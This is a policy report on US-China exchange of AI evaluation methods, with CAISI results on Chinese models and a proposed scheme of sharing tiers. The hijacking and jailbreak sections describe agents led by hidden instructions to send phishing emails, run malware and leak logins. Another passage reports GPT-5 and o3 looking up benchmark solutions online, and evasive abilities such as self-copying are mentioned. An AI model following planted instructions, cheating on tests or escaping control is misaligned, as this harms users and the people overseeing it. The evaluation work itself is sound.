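An agent rereads its earlier work at each step, so its total input can be very large. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads 1 million distinct tokens, but rereading brings its total input to 15 million. Its weighted total is 930,000 tokens, made up of 400,000 for writing, 230,000 for the distinct tokens it read and 300,000 for total input. That is just under the limit of 1 million that CAISI set for one of its hacking tests. The Shanghai laboratory's PACEbench counts steps instead, and a single step can use a few hundred tokens or many thousands. The two teams would have to agree on a common limit before comparing scores.

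### How far behind are the Chinese models?

In 2025 the gap between the US and Chinese models was widest in hacking and software engineering. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 36.7% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, while Opus 4 solved 66.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and Opus 4 scored 90.2%.

Those scores come from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2025) judged the Moonshot model only a modest improvement on V3.1, which understates some of its results. Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, 14 points above V3.1, and had the highest score of all seven models on one mathematics test. On Cybench, another hacking test, it did no better than V3.1.

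For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students and questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 should succeed about 7% of the time. V4's ability was close to GPT-5's, and GPT-5 was eight months old.

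DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI included two tests with non-public questions, and V4 did poorly on both. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is good evidence against cherry-picking. But V4 may have needed different prompts or tools to do its best on the tests DeepSeek had not reported.

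A single ability score also hides a model's strengths. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it by 14 points on hacking and 16 on PortBench. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and a different weighting would change the estimated lag.

This helps to explain why Chinese accounts of the gap can sound so different. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap in scores can be small on an easy test even when one model is many months behind. The figures for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, show the same pattern:

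| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4% | – | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older.

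Moonshot's Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluated it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models did in an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

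The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a full attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-protected company.

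### Hijacking, jailbreaks and political answers

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. CAISI has published its method of testing for this, which builds on a public test called AgentDojo. The agent starts a legitimate task and comes across data containing the attacker's instructions. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries them out.

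In 2025, agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American frontier models. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. NIST announced the ratio without the underlying rates, so the practical danger is hard to judge. The ratio could mean that the DeepSeek agents followed 12% of the instructions and the American ones 1%, or 96% and 8%.

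GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, attacker's goal and route, then tried it on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software that searches for attacks suited to a particular model, but only for one attacker's goal and one route. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

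Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests in the 2025 tests, while American models answered 8%. The GLM-5.2 evaluation used 30 malicious hacking requests and, for each model, the best of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

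But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it with no stated malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it either. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI noted that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so CAISI's results show only the minimum risk of misuse.

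The political results appear only in the two 2025 evaluations. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed, on average, with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal agreement in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI enlarged its question set after the DeepSeek report, so the scores from the two evaluations are not comparable.

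### Are the evaluations fair?

Most of CAISI's headline findings compare Chinese open-weight models with the best closed American ones. That is reasonable for estimating the American lead, but a company that wants to run a model on its own servers cannot choose GPT-5. DeepSeek V3.1 was only about 6 points behind OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, and 12 points ahead of it on a test of fixing real software.

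Cost comparisons also depend on which models are compared. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini. In 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and it published its rule for choosing the American model. Publishing both weakens the suspicion that CAISI reports only results that favor American companies.

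The treatment of safeguards is a better reason for complaint. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it ran the American models with their developers' outside protections, including filters for dangerous subjects, and the Chinese models with only their built-in refusals. CAISI chose these conditions because they match what a user gets with each model. An American customer who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without filters, so the results are useful to that customer, but they do not show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than an American developer does. To find out, CAISI could test all the models without filters or with the same filter.

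For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without those outside protections, so that refusals would not lower their scores. All the models kept their built-in refusals, but GLM-5.2 did not refuse the exploit tasks, so refusals probably do not explain its lower score on them.

Hartford, an American developer of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the 2025 report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. He was right to separate these from hijacking and jailbreaks, which show that a model is easy to abuse, not that its developer sabotaged it. Open weights also protect users in some ways, since people can inspect them and run them entirely on American hardware, as Just Security acknowledged while arguing for restrictions on Chinese models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that ordinary evaluations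 may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. An evaluation that finds no backdoor is therefore reassuring only if it could have detected one.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick made the 2025 report harder to read as a technical document by announcing it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and declaring that American AI "dominates". Axios quoted a supporter who mentioned in the same sentence how easily Chinese models can be subverted and how they promote Party narratives. CAISI can fairly answer that its remit includes foreign influence and that it reported the two sets of results separately. Users also have good reason to want to know about political bias. But Chinese testers would have to accept an American judgement about which political statements are misleading, a difficulty they wouldn't face in agreeing on whether a model had broken into a practice machine.

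Chinese commentary on American assessments can be just as political. In September 2026 the website Huxiu (2026) published a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. In their introduction, the Chinese editors described the alleged threats as a way to lobby the American government to suppress China. They were not responding to CAISI, but it would face the same suspicion if it produced such rapid assessments.

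### Assessor and partner

In an exchange, Chinese testers would be asked to speak openly with CAISI, which publishes weaknesses it finds in Chinese models. If a Moonshot engineer explained which prompts get past Kimi's refusals, CAISI could use those prompts in its next evaluation. CAISI cannot credibly promise to disregard what it learns, but it could promise not to attribute anything said at the meeting, and both sides could keep unpublished weaknesses off the agenda.

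CAISI's role could also draw objections in Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid to remove. Legislators who take that view may ask why CAISI is helping Chinese laboratories improve their tests. CAISI's managers would need to explain what American testers had learned in return.

CAISI also has better access to both countries' models. It can run Chinese open-weight models itself and has tested American models without their external safeguards. A Chinese laboratory that has only the public versions of closed American models cannot reproduce those results. Chinese participants may ask for the same access, but CAISI could not grant it on the developers' behalf.

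CAISI already knows the leading Chinese open-weight models well. It does not need Chinese testers to supply the models or reveal their scores, so a meeting can concentrate on how each side obtained its results. GLM-5.2 would be a good place to start. CAISI tested a compressed version because it believed Z.ai served the same version to its customers, and Z.ai could easily confirm this.

The two sides could also discuss why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own evaluation, with an error margin of 0.9 points, but 24.4% in the joint evaluation with Britain. Neither report explains the difference. ExploitBench and the model's weights are both public, so a Chinese team could run the test itself and see which score it gets.

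CAISI has also already published findings on cheating by models. When it checked records of models taking Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. PACEbench also uses known software flaws, so it may have had the same problem. CAISI and the PACEbench team could each explain how they control internet access and decide whether a solution counts, without disclosing a new attack or an unpublished score.

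## Sorting evaluation knowledge by how safely it can be shared

American and Chinese testers could safely compare how they calculate a margin of error, but they should not discuss a working attack on software that people still use. Most of what they know falls between the two, so someone has to decide item by item what to bring to a meeting.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out the main published method for judging technical cooperation between rivals. They noted that existing safeguards are mostly general. A university, for example, may have to check a foreign colleague's name against sanctions lists and the research subject against an export-control list. Few of these procedures consider what makes a particular technology risky to work on together.

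### Four risks and four areas of work

Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, makes it safer but also more useful.
- It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular, through the results or through knowledge and equipment that the rival gains along the way.
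- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know those networks in detail.
- It could give the rival an opening to cause harm, such as a chance to plant a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of technical work against these risks.

| Area | Advances capability worldwide | Advances the rival's capability | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
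|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

The ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, all of whom listed Western affiliations. Chinese testers might rate the areas differently, especially if their partner were an office that publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models. Bucknall and colleagues also left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. They concluded that protocols and verification were better suited to cooperation, but said this was no reason to avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure.

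### Why evaluations expose more

In this scheme, a protocol is a written procedure or standard, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Writing one mostly means agreeing on things both sides already know, so neither reveals much. The greater danger is political, because governments and companies use standards negotiations to advance their own interests.

Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" broadly, for technical procedures that could certify a claim about an AI system or its hardware. Verification rates well for safe sharing because the two sides can choose the claim in advance. The researchers compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly over each other's territory using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Some risk remains, because an inspector counting chips in a data centre might also notice its security systems, and a partner who helps design a checking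 tool could build in a way to cheat it.

An evaluation starts with an open question about what a model can do, so nobody can limit the findings in advance in the same way. Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, and the techniques for doing so can make the model better at ordinary work. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A tester who shares an unpublished technique like this may help the other side improve its models.

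Tests for weapons and cyberattacks expose the most, because they can contain a great deal of specialist knowledge. A good question about biological weapons may reveal which steps are difficult, since an expert has to know this to write it. Tests for false or biased content don't have this problem. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability into a model a way to measure progress.

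The ratings cover broad areas, and some work within an area carries much less risk than its rating suggests. Infrastructure is rated "moderate" for sensitive information, but Bucknall and colleagues thought that general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Beijing developer), probably does not carry this risk. They also considered basic research on the science of evaluation less likely to leak anything sensitive. A planner who avoided the whole area called "evaluations" would therefore rule out some of the safest subjects.

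Guest and Williams (2024) had already divided evaluations more finely in *Topics for track IIs*, their advice on Track 2 dialogues (meetings of experts outside government). They separated tests of offensive abilities from tests of evasive ones. An offensive ability, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, could help one country attack another. An evasive ability helps a model escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not run.

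Guest and Williams thought it safer to share methods for testing evasive abilities than offensive ones, because it is hard to see how a rival would use a model's escape from human control as a weapon. A government might also prefer its rivals to be unsure how good their own offensive AI is. By this standard, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for deception and self-replication would be safer to share than its hacking tests.

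The categories overlap somewhat. An agent that can set itself up on a new server is probably good at other long computer tasks, so a technique for bringing out that ability could also help someone build a better hacking agent.

### Six sharing tiers

Neither paper divides evaluation knowledge into tiers. The six tiers in the table below, their order, the column on what the giver gains and the verdicts are this report's own judgements, made for planning an exchange. Much of the reasoning about what a rival gains comes from Bucknall and colleagues and from Guest and Williams.

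| Sharing tier | Example | What a rival gains | What the giver gains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and risk categories | What counts as "loss of control" | Some idea of what worries the other side | Fewer misunderstandings | Share |
| Statistical and reporting practice | Attempts per task, error margins, partial credit | Better measurement of its own models | Foreign results it can interpret | Share, with public or invented figures |
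| General testing software and protocols | Inspect, isolating a test network, checking for cheating | More reliable tests and some help with running agents | Tests it can rerun, and outsiders who may find its mistakes | Share what is public, review the rest |
| Elicitation know-how | Prompts, tools and settings that raise a score | Possibly a more capable model | Evidence of whether its own tests underestimate models | Share published techniques, decide on others case by case |
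| Held-out questions and hazard expertise | Unpublished hacking tasks, marking guides for weapons questions | Answers to train on and knowledge of the difficult steps | A second opinion on the questions, at the cost of their secrecy | Withhold |
| Results on unreleased models, working attacks and classified tests | A flaw with no fix, the NSA's hacking benchmark | Knowledge of the other side's lead, or a usable weapon | Very little that testers could justify | Exclude |

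Terms and risk categories have the most support from earlier work. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) analysed more than 40 AI policy and corporate documents to find where the two countries' concerns overlap. Common standards for classifying risks also came first in the Chinese commentary on the November round of official talks.

Sharing statistical practice costs little. It could clear up the unexplained scores on PACEbench and ExploitBench, for example, without making any model more capable.

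Sharing software requires more care than its place in the table suggests, particularly if the software tests safeguards. A program that measures how reliably a filter blocks requests for help making nerve gas could also measure how reliably it blocks criticism of the Communist Party. Guest and Williams raised this concern about techniques for preventing misuse. CAISI would have to decide whether it was willing to share software that could help with both. If not, it could share only software that tests models' abilities.

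Elicitation is the hardest tier to judge because the benefit and the danger come from the same knowledge. Americans who use Chinese open-weight models are exposed to whatever the developers' tests miss. Better elicitation in Shanghai or Beijing could reveal a dangerous ability before release, but the same technique could make the next Chinese model better at hacking. Bucknall and colleagues thought the effect on the global frontier would be minimal compared with that of dedicated efforts to improve models, which is somewhat reassuring for modest techniques.

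Published techniques are a reasonable place to start. For example, testers could discuss why Z.ai's prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests without revealing anything private. For an unpublished technique, a reviewer could ask whether it works only in the test or also improves the model's everyday work. A correction to a faulty tool is fairly safe to share, but a general method for keeping an agent on track for 12 hours is valuable to any developer.

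The verdict on unreleased models applies to testers, not to governments. Governments sometimes reveal their strength deliberately, and Guest and Williams cited cases in which this was stabilising. They also described two formal models of technology races. In one, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Political leaders might therefore have good reasons to disclose a result, but a tester should not make that decision during a technical discussion.

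A developer can publish a rating and still restrict the ability behind it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. After that announcement, American testers could discuss what "critical" means, but sharing the tasks Astra solved, or how it solved them, would still require separate decisions.

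### Taking a cyberattack evaluation apart

A single evaluation usually contains material from several tiers. Consider the test with 40 practice machines, in which a model has to break into each machine and fetch a hidden file. A team preparing to discuss it could divide it up like this:

| Part of the test | What the team could discuss | What it should hold back | Sharing tier |
|---|---|---|---|
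| Goal | Fetching the file counts as a successful break-in | Which real systems the machines imitate | Terms and risk categories |
| Scoring | Five attempts per machine, and how to calculate the error margin | The scores of unreleased models | Statistical and reporting practice |
| Set-up | How to cut the machines off from the internet | Details of the agency's own networks | General testing software and protocols |
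| Agent | A public agent and its token limit | Private prompts and hacking tools | Elicitation know-how |
| Machines | Two or three retired examples with published flaws | The machines still in use, and why experts chose them | Held-out questions and hazard expertise |
| Output | How many machines a public model broke into | Any new attack code the model wrote | Working attacks |

The items in the "hold back" column often belong to a higher tier than the part of the test they come from. For example, the layout of a government network is sensitive even though the software that isolates the test is not. Reviewers would therefore have to read the actual slides and code, because they could tell little about the contents from a title such as "test set-up".

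Full records of test runs are especially hard to share safely. A record of one successful run can contain the team's prompt, the agent's tools, a description of the machine and every command in the attack. Yet testers need these records to find out whether a score is genuine. CAISI, which caught models cheating on Cybench by searching such records, could explain its search method to Chinese testers or show them a record of a public model working on a public task. It should not send them unedited records from a private test.

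Another reason to protect the practice machines more than ordinary test software is that a developer could use them to train a model to hack better. Each machine comes with a program that automatically checks whether the model has fetched the file, so the developer could run the model thousands of times and reward each success. Forty machines might not be enough to teach it much, but software that generates new machines could supply as many as the developer wanted. That generator therefore belongs with the held-out questions, even if it contains no secret attack.

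The harm from sharing also depends on what is already public. ExploitBench is public, so discussing its tasks gives a Chinese team little that it could not get by downloading them. Sharing a private set of equally difficult tasks would give the team new training material and spoil the test for the Americans.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

In December 2026 two American developers had to decide how much to say about a finding from the top tier. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

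The companies reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought their own move to post-quantum cryptography forward to the first half of 2027.

The findings meet every condition for the top tier. They came from unreleased models and concern cryptography in use, and a description of the method could help someone develop an attack. The companies did not explain why they withheld the dates. One plausible reason is that a date would help a rival work out which generation of models made the discovery and estimate how long its own models might need to catch up.

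Even the announcement gave a rival useful information. 吕 (2026) reported it in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* for the Chinese business news service Yicai the next morning, Beijing time. Chinese readers learned that unreleased American models could find such weaknesses and that two teams had done so separately, which makes a fluke less likely. They also learned that the post-quantum standards were not affected, which narrows the search.

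Withholding the method may only delay a rival. The companies warned that laboratories outside America are also doing this research. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) described a report by researchers in Finland and China, who credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. These were in technologies meant to protect data against future advances in computing, so they are probably different from the ones the American companies found. But the report shows that Chinese models can contribute to this kind of work.

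A delay is still valuable if defenders use the time to replace the vulnerable cryptography. This suggests attaching a review date to items in the top tier. Once most of the important systems have moved to the new standards, the method will be less dangerous and researchers will have more reason to publish it. Data copied earlier would still be at risk, and the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

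Secrecy also made the warnings harder to understand. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently mixed messages from government and industry that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. If a finding of this kind required an urgent warning to China, the proposed incident channel would be better than a testers' meeting, because officials could agree on the wording beforehand.

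### How items move between tiers

Four months earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic explained both because neither affected any system in use.

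At the end of November, Anthropic took more precautions with a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company shared its results with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The findings announced on 5 December, however, concerned cryptography in use, and the companies kept the methods secret.

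Researchers used AI to find all of these weaknesses in cryptography, yet the developers handled them in three different ways. A rule that put "AI and cryptography" in a single tier would have been wrong at least once. Whether real systems depend on the weakness matters more than the subject. As models improve, routine tests are also more likely to turn up something dangerous.

Some items become safer to share over time. The prompt "think step by step" was once a valuable discovery and is now common knowledge. Test questions also lose their value as secrets once they leak or every leading model can answer them. But an old question about weapons may remain dangerous after it stops being useful for testing models.

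Other items become more sensitive as models improve, even if the items themselves stay the same. A program that lets a model type commands and retry after errors is fairly harmless when the model cannot hack, but the same program could let a much better model carry out attacks on its own. A list of topics approved at a spring meeting could therefore be out of date by autumn. Reviewers should check the list again before each session and whenever a new model scores far higher than earlier ones on the tests under discussion.

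### Harmless details that add up

A participant can also reveal a secret through several remarks that are harmless on their own. Suppose an American tester mentions during a session on statistics that a recent test used 40 machines and had a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 40), where *p* is the share of machines the model broke into. It rounds to 5 points only if the model broke into 4, 5, 35 or 36 machines. If a colleague then says that the team needs harder machines, the Chinese participants can guess that the model broke into about 90% of them.

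The tester never mentioned the score, and both remarks were about subjects the table of tiers treats as safe. Testers can avoid this by taking every example from a published evaluation or making up the numbers. Technical ways of comparing methods while hiding the results may also help, but they cannot stop someone from revealing too much in informal conversation.

Guest and Williams described similar leaks that involve no numbers. If a developer has just started testing for a particular danger, outsiders may conclude that its models are close to posing it. Some advice about testing is useful only for very capable models, so anyone who offers it implies that they have one. Even the choice of topics can be revealing. A delegation that keeps returning to AI-designed pathogens may give the impression, rightly or wrongly, that its country has seen something alarming.

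Readers could also combine the December announcements to guess which encryption methods were weak. On 2 December the NSA published guidance telling operators of sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites and sign software. Three days later, the companies disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Matishak and Martin noted that the guidance did not describe any of the methods as broken, so readers might easily guess wrong. But someone looking for the weaknesses would still have had a shorter list of methods to start from.

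Reviewers therefore need to consider everything planned for a meeting together, along with what the same people have said before. Both delegations could also answer a fixed list of questions agreed on months earlier, so that the choice of questions would reveal less about what either side had recently discovered. A delegation that suddenly refused to answer one would still attract attention, so the list should leave out anything either side might later need to avoid.

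### Can testers separate a method from the hazard?

A sceptic could accept all these precautions and still object that the tiers are a false division, because a method for testing a dangerous ability always contains some knowledge of the danger and can't be shared without it.

The objection is strongest when testers need expert knowledge to mark the answers. To judge whether a model has given correct instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, they need a marking guide that describes correct instructions. If the dangerous details were removed, testers could not use the guide to distinguish good answers from bad ones. CAISI's testers could discuss how they count refusals to biological questions without discussing how to make anything, but they would learn less about whether the answers would help an attacker.

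The parts that are safe to share are easier to separate in hacking tests. The program that scores attempts on the 40 machines only compares two pieces of text, so it contains no information about how to break in. Two teams could discuss the scoring program, the number of attempts and how the network is isolated without sharing their machines.

US and Chinese evaluation bodies would have more trouble convincing each other that a new attack works. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explained that anyone can check a full attack, such as the one on HAWK, by running its code, but sharing the code also shares the attack. For a subtler result, such as the one on AES, a computer can check a formal proof, though experts may still have to confirm that the proof states the right theorem. An ordinary proof may also reveal the idea behind the attack.

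The United States set a precedent for sharing safety methods in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues noted that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Evaluation bodies can share statistical practice and general test software for the same reason, but an exchange should leave out marking guides for biological weapons evaluations, which would reveal sensitive information, even if its organisers want to cover every major risk.

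## Comparing methods without revealing results

Two teams can check whether their testing methods agree by trying both on a model that neither has to protect. An open-weight model works well because each team can download the same file and run it on its own computers. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from how the teams ran or marked the test.

Government institutes have compared methods this way since 2024, without China. American and Chinese testers could use the same procedure, but they would need further precautions whenever one side wanted to use a private model or test, or to cover a dangerous subject.

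### Joint tests of public models

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024, just before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore each ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, and they met weekly to compare results. Some of the benchmarks were already too easy for leading models, but the teams wanted to learn about the testing procedure rather than the model.

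One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers and found that the gap came from differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how long they let the model reason, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

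On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts:

| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The highest and lowest scores were more than nine points apart, although nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had spent extra time improving their prompt. The teams reported the range of scores across prompting methods to describe the model fairly. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could do the same before arguing about whose figure is right.

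The network has run two more exercises, and two of its members have run one of their own.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Languages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, on one benchmark | Maths, reading, general knowledge |
| Second, 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks |
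| Third, 2025 | The same nine | Unnamed | 9 | Data leaks, fraud, hacking |
| Bilateral, published 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed agents | – | Data leaks in routine work |

The second exercise mostly compared how the institutes marked answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and the other institutes judged the answers in languages their staff spoke. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. Two teams can therefore learn a good deal by marking the same answers, even if only one runs the model.

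Marking was less reliable when the institutes tested agents. In the third exercise, one automated judge disagreed with human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the automated judges were usually more lenient than people, but that both were stricter in Mandarin. Each model ran only 156 tasks per language, once each, so the pattern may not hold in a larger test. Chinese testers would be well placed to check it. If it holds, an American team that relied on such a judge could mark answers in Mandarin too harshly.

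The hacking part of the exercise was the closest to a controlled experiment. Teams from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models the same public tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They then changed one setting at a time. New prompts made no significant difference, unlike in the 2024 reading test. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's.

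Removing a tool also mattered less than expected because the models found workarounds. Without their Python tool, for instance, they could still run Python from the command line. But on one benchmark this used 13 times as many tokens for one model and 120 times as many for the other, so a team with a tight token limit could have recorded many of those attempts as failures.

The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", so four of ten attempts failed. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Such faults are easy to miss when only one team reads the records.

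The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, though the hacking teams used CAISI's version of the Cybench tasks. The United States remains a member of the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same members as in 2024, nine countries and the EU, so China is still not a member.

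The network's first guidance on good practice, completed in 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark, keep evaluations comparable and bring out a model's abilities. Chinese testers can use it without joining the network, and it would give both sides a ready-made list of settings to record. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends publishing methods and model settings while withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil a test.

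Comparing scores can reveal a team's private methods even when the model is public. If CAISI scores 60% with GLM-5.2 using its own tools and a Chinese team scores 40% using a public agent, the Chinese team learns that CAISI's tools add about 20 points. Both teams should start with the same public agent and add only tools they are willing to discuss.

### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose an American and a Chinese team run the same open-weight model on the same 200 public tasks. Team A's model solves 124 and team B's solves 102, so their scores are 62% and 51%. Before looking for a cause, they need to know whether luck could explain the 11-point gap. For that they have to compare the results task by task:

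| | B solved | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solved | 90 | 34 | 124 |
| A failed | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

The 154 tasks on which the teams got the same result say nothing about which method gets more out of the model. The evidence is in the other 46. If the methods were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, and the split would be close to 23 and 23. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

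(34 − 12)² / (34 + 12) = 22² / 46 ≈ 10.5

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty. A value of 10.5 or more would occur about once in 800 comparisons, so the teams can be fairly confident that the gap is real. Its size is less certain, with a standard error of about 3.3 points and a 95% range of roughly 4.5 to 17.5 points.

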